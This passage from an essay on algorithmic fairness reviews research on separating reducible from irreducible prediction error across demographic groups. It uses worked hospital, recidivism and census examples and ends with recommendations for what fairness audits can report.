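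They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from words in their clinical notes. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them differed widely. White patients were 71% of the total but did not have the lowest error, so the number of examples can't be the only cause of the differences between groups. Across five ethnic groups, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients. Some of this range may be due to chance, because the smallest group had fewer than 600 patients in all.

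A hospital that finds high prediction error among cancer patients knows where to look for better measurements, but not which ones would help. Sometimes more examples may be enough. In a third test, a model predicted book ratings from reviews, with a squared error of 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. The results suggest that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

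### Equal measurement noise, unequal errors

In the hospital example, the test was worse for one group. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that a gap between groups can also arise when measurements are equally noisy for everyone and the training data are unlimited.

In one example, the aim is to predict a number from a noisy measurement of it, such as a student's knowledge from an exam score. The number averages 1 with a variance of 0.5 in the larger group, and 4 with a variance of 1 in the other group, which is half as large. The measurement adds random noise with a variance of 1 in both groups.

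The average over all students is 2, and the total variance of their knowledge is 8/3. The best straight line has a slope of (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11, because part of any unusual score is probably noise. It therefore pulls every prediction towards the overall average:

prediction = 6/11 + (8/11) × score

For the smaller group, the average prediction is 38/11, or 3.45, which is 0.55 too low. For the larger group, it is 1.27, which is 0.27 too high. The exam works the same way for everyone, but a school that used these predictions would underestimate the stronger group.

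If the model has each student's group as an input, it can use a separate line for each group and get both averages right. Its squared error also falls in both groups, from 0.64 to 0.34 in the larger one and from 0.90 to 0.52 in the smaller one. But two students with the same score now get predictions 1.8 points apart if they are in different groups. Khani and Liang count this as unfairness between individuals rather than groups.

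Even then, the squared errors are unequal, because students in the smaller group vary more. Neither more data nor a separate model for each group would change this. Measuring each student several times would help, and would also show how noisy the exam is.

The researchers then added equal noise to real data on crime in US communities, law students' grades and secondary-school results. The noise generally widened gaps when the groups had different averages, variances or sizes. It had little effect on the gap between male and female law students, whose data were very similar. A gap that appears irreducible can therefore be evidence that everyone's records are too imprecise, even if nobody measured one group less carefully.

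### What disagreement between models detects

Ali and colleagues' method works only if disagreement between models reveals which errors are reducible. There are problems in both directions.

If someone's true chance of reoffending is 50%, "yes" and "no" are equally good predictions. Equally accurate models can disagree about this person even with unlimited data, and choosing one model over another would not reduce the expected error. Ali and colleagues accept that the ambiguous region may contain some aleatoric errors.

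They are more confident that errors outside the region are all aleatoric, but this requires a class of models that is flexible enough. Their main tests used linear classifiers, with only seven features for the COMPAS data. Such models could all miss the same pattern, as the cellular automaton models did. A better model might therefore remove part of the 24-point gap among the other defendants, and better records might remove another part.

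Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead use disagreement to find people whose predictions depend on which training sample the developer used. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated, for each person, the chance that two of the models would agree. If 51 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 50 predict the opposite, that chance is about one half.

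Random forests trained on the COMPAS data made effectively arbitrary predictions for nearly a quarter of the defendants, although the models' average error rates differed little by race. The arbitrariness seems unfair whether or not a better model could predict what these defendants would do.

Cooper and colleagues propose combining the models and making no prediction when the chance of agreement is too low, for example below 0.75. They report that error rates were then nearly equal across groups on most standard datasets, even though they used no method designed for fairness. They conclude that many published gaps between groups come from testing only a few models.

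That conclusion needs checking, because the error rates in the paper look too low. For the census income data, it gives average false negative rates (the share of high earners the model misses) of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women before any predictions are withheld. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of model on the same data and found 39% and 45%. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in these data are high earners, so at Chen's rates the missed high earners would make up about 12% of all men and 5% of all women. Cooper and colleagues may therefore have divided the number of missed high earners by everyone in the group, rather than by the number of high earners. If so, nearly equal figures would not show that the models miss high earners equally often.

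Withholding predictions also leaves the hard cases for someone else to decide. On the income data, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people for whom the system made no prediction, and these people were more often men. An audit of the remaining predictions would not show how the other cases turned out.

### When better algorithms cannot help

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, also separate problems in the data from problems in the model, but include the fairness requirement in the definition. They ask how accurate a classifier could be if its developer knew the true distribution of the data and had to keep the gap between groups below a chosen limit. Aleatoric discrimination is the restriction the data place on this best accuracy, and epistemic discrimination is how far an actual model falls short of that accuracy.

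In the hospital example, the best possible accuracy is 80% if the error rates can differ by any amount and 70% if they must be equal. The hospital's model has error rates 19 points apart and an accuracy of 78.5%. With the same gap, the best possible error rates are 11% and 30%, for an accuracy of 79.5%. The model's epistemic discrimination is its shortfall from that accuracy, one percentage point.

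Aleatoric and epistemic discrimination differ from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A Bayes-optimal classifier has no epistemic uncertainty but may still violate a fairness requirement. A classifier that randomly reverses a quarter of group A's test results has a large excess error but no epistemic discrimination, because it is as accurate as a classifier with equal error rates can be.

Wang and colleagues found that the best existing fairness methods came close to their estimate of the limit on several standard datasets. They trained and tested the methods on the same data to avoid errors from small samples. The results suggest that new algorithms could do little better on these datasets.

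They then erased some of the entries. In the census data, each entry had a 10% chance of being erased for men and a 10%, 50% or 70% chance for women. They did the same by race in the COMPAS data. They filled each gap with the most common value, as many analysts do. As more of one group's entries went missing, the highest achievable accuracy fell, and so did the accuracy of the fairness method they tested.

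Wang and colleagues classify this loss as aleatoric, although it came entirely from missing entries. An auditor who ignored all aleatoric loss would excuse an organisation that kept worse records on women. Wang and colleagues instead recommend using the limit to guide data collection.

### Why equal performance is an unreliable test

Equal error rates are also a poor sign that a model is fair. A hospital that tossed a coin for every diagnosis would be wrong half the time in both groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that good models generally perform unequally across groups, even when their training data are plentiful and representative.

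They analysed six ways in which groups might differ. For instance, the groups might have different records but the same relationship between records and outcomes, or the outcome might be more common in one group. Bayes-optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of the six cases.

Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will die, and the best model is wrong for 10% of patients with typical records and 50% of those with ambiguous ones. If 20% of group A's records and 60% of group B's are ambiguous, the error rate is 18% for group A and 34% for group B. The model treats identical records the same way in both groups, and the gap comes only from the mix of records.

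Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking for this by weighting some patients more heavily, so that the whole population has the same mix of records as group B. In the example, the error over the reweighted population is also 34%, so the difference in mix explains the gap. An auditor who compared only the raw error rates might have wrongly blamed the model.

This check does not show that the errors are irreducible. A worse model might be wrong about 30% of the patients with typical records, regardless of group. The error rates for Group B and the reweighted population would then both be 42%. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not distinguish errors caused by a poor model from unavoidable ones.

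Comparing models that have different information can help show whether error is reducible. Using data from a US census survey, Pfohl and colleagues tested whether adding race and ethnicity to a model's other inputs improved its predictions. The addition improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly all groups, but made less difference to predictions of income. Some of the first insurance model's error could therefore be reduced with data the researchers already had.

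Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that unequal irreducible error creates a trade-off between fairness and average error. Let p be group B's share of the population, and let ε be group A's error divided by group B's. The average error is

p × (B's error) + (1 − p) × (A's error) = (B's error) × [p + (1 − p)ε]

Group B's error can't be below its Bayes error, so the average error is at least B's Bayes error times the expression in brackets. Than states a slightly weaker version of this bound. In the first hospital example, p is 0.5 and B's Bayes error is 30%. If the two groups have equal errors, ε is 1 and the average error must be at least 30%. If ε is 1/3, the average can be as low as 20%.

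Another of Than's theorems applies the same formula to a limited class of models, replacing the Bayes error with the lowest error any model in that class can reach for the group. A gap that looks unavoidable for a linear model might disappear with a more flexible one.

Another theorem covers learning from limited data when perfect predictions are possible in principle. It shows that, for any learning method, there are cases in which the expected ratio of the groups' errors, with a small adjustment for errors near zero, is at least about 1/4. Than concludes that inequality is unavoidable, but this does not follow from the theorem, because equal errors give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound. In practice, though, small groups are often harder to learn about.

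The trade-off in the hospital example supports Ali and colleagues' objection to forcing equality, but the trade-off applies only while the information stays the same. Than also recommends richer features and better coverage of small groups, and warns against concluding that efforts to improve fairness are futile.

### What an audit can report

An audit can start with each group's total error, including false positive and false negative rates where they matter. These are the errors people experience, and auditors can measure them without estimating irreducible error, though they still need enough cases. With 300 test patients in each hospital group, the 95% intervals would be about 8–16% for group A and 26–36% for group B. Those intervals are narrow enough to show a gap in total error, but not a one-point difference in excess error.

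The audit can then report an estimated floor for each group, with its uncertainty and assumptions. Suppose the hospital doesn't know the Bayes errors and uses the nearest-neighbour rule to estimate them. With unlimited data, the rule would be wrong for 18% of group A and 42% of group B, which puts the floors within 10–18% and 30–42%. The floors also can't exceed the model's own error rates of 12% and 31%, so the excess error is between zero and two percentage points in group A and between zero and one in group B. These ranges overlap, so the audit can't determine which group has the larger excess, and a finite sample would add more uncertainty.

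Finally, the audit should describe the information set for each group. For the hospital, the most important fact is that the test is right for 90% of patients in group A and 70% in group B. Other audits may need to report how many entries are missing, whether annotators disagreed about the labels, and whether anyone discarded one group's training examples as noise.

This description also helps people judge whether a gap is unfair. If a better test for group B exists and the hospital chose not to buy it, calling the extra errors irreducible is a poor excuse. If nobody knows how to make a better test, the hospital is less to blame, but patients in group B still need to know that their results are less reliable.
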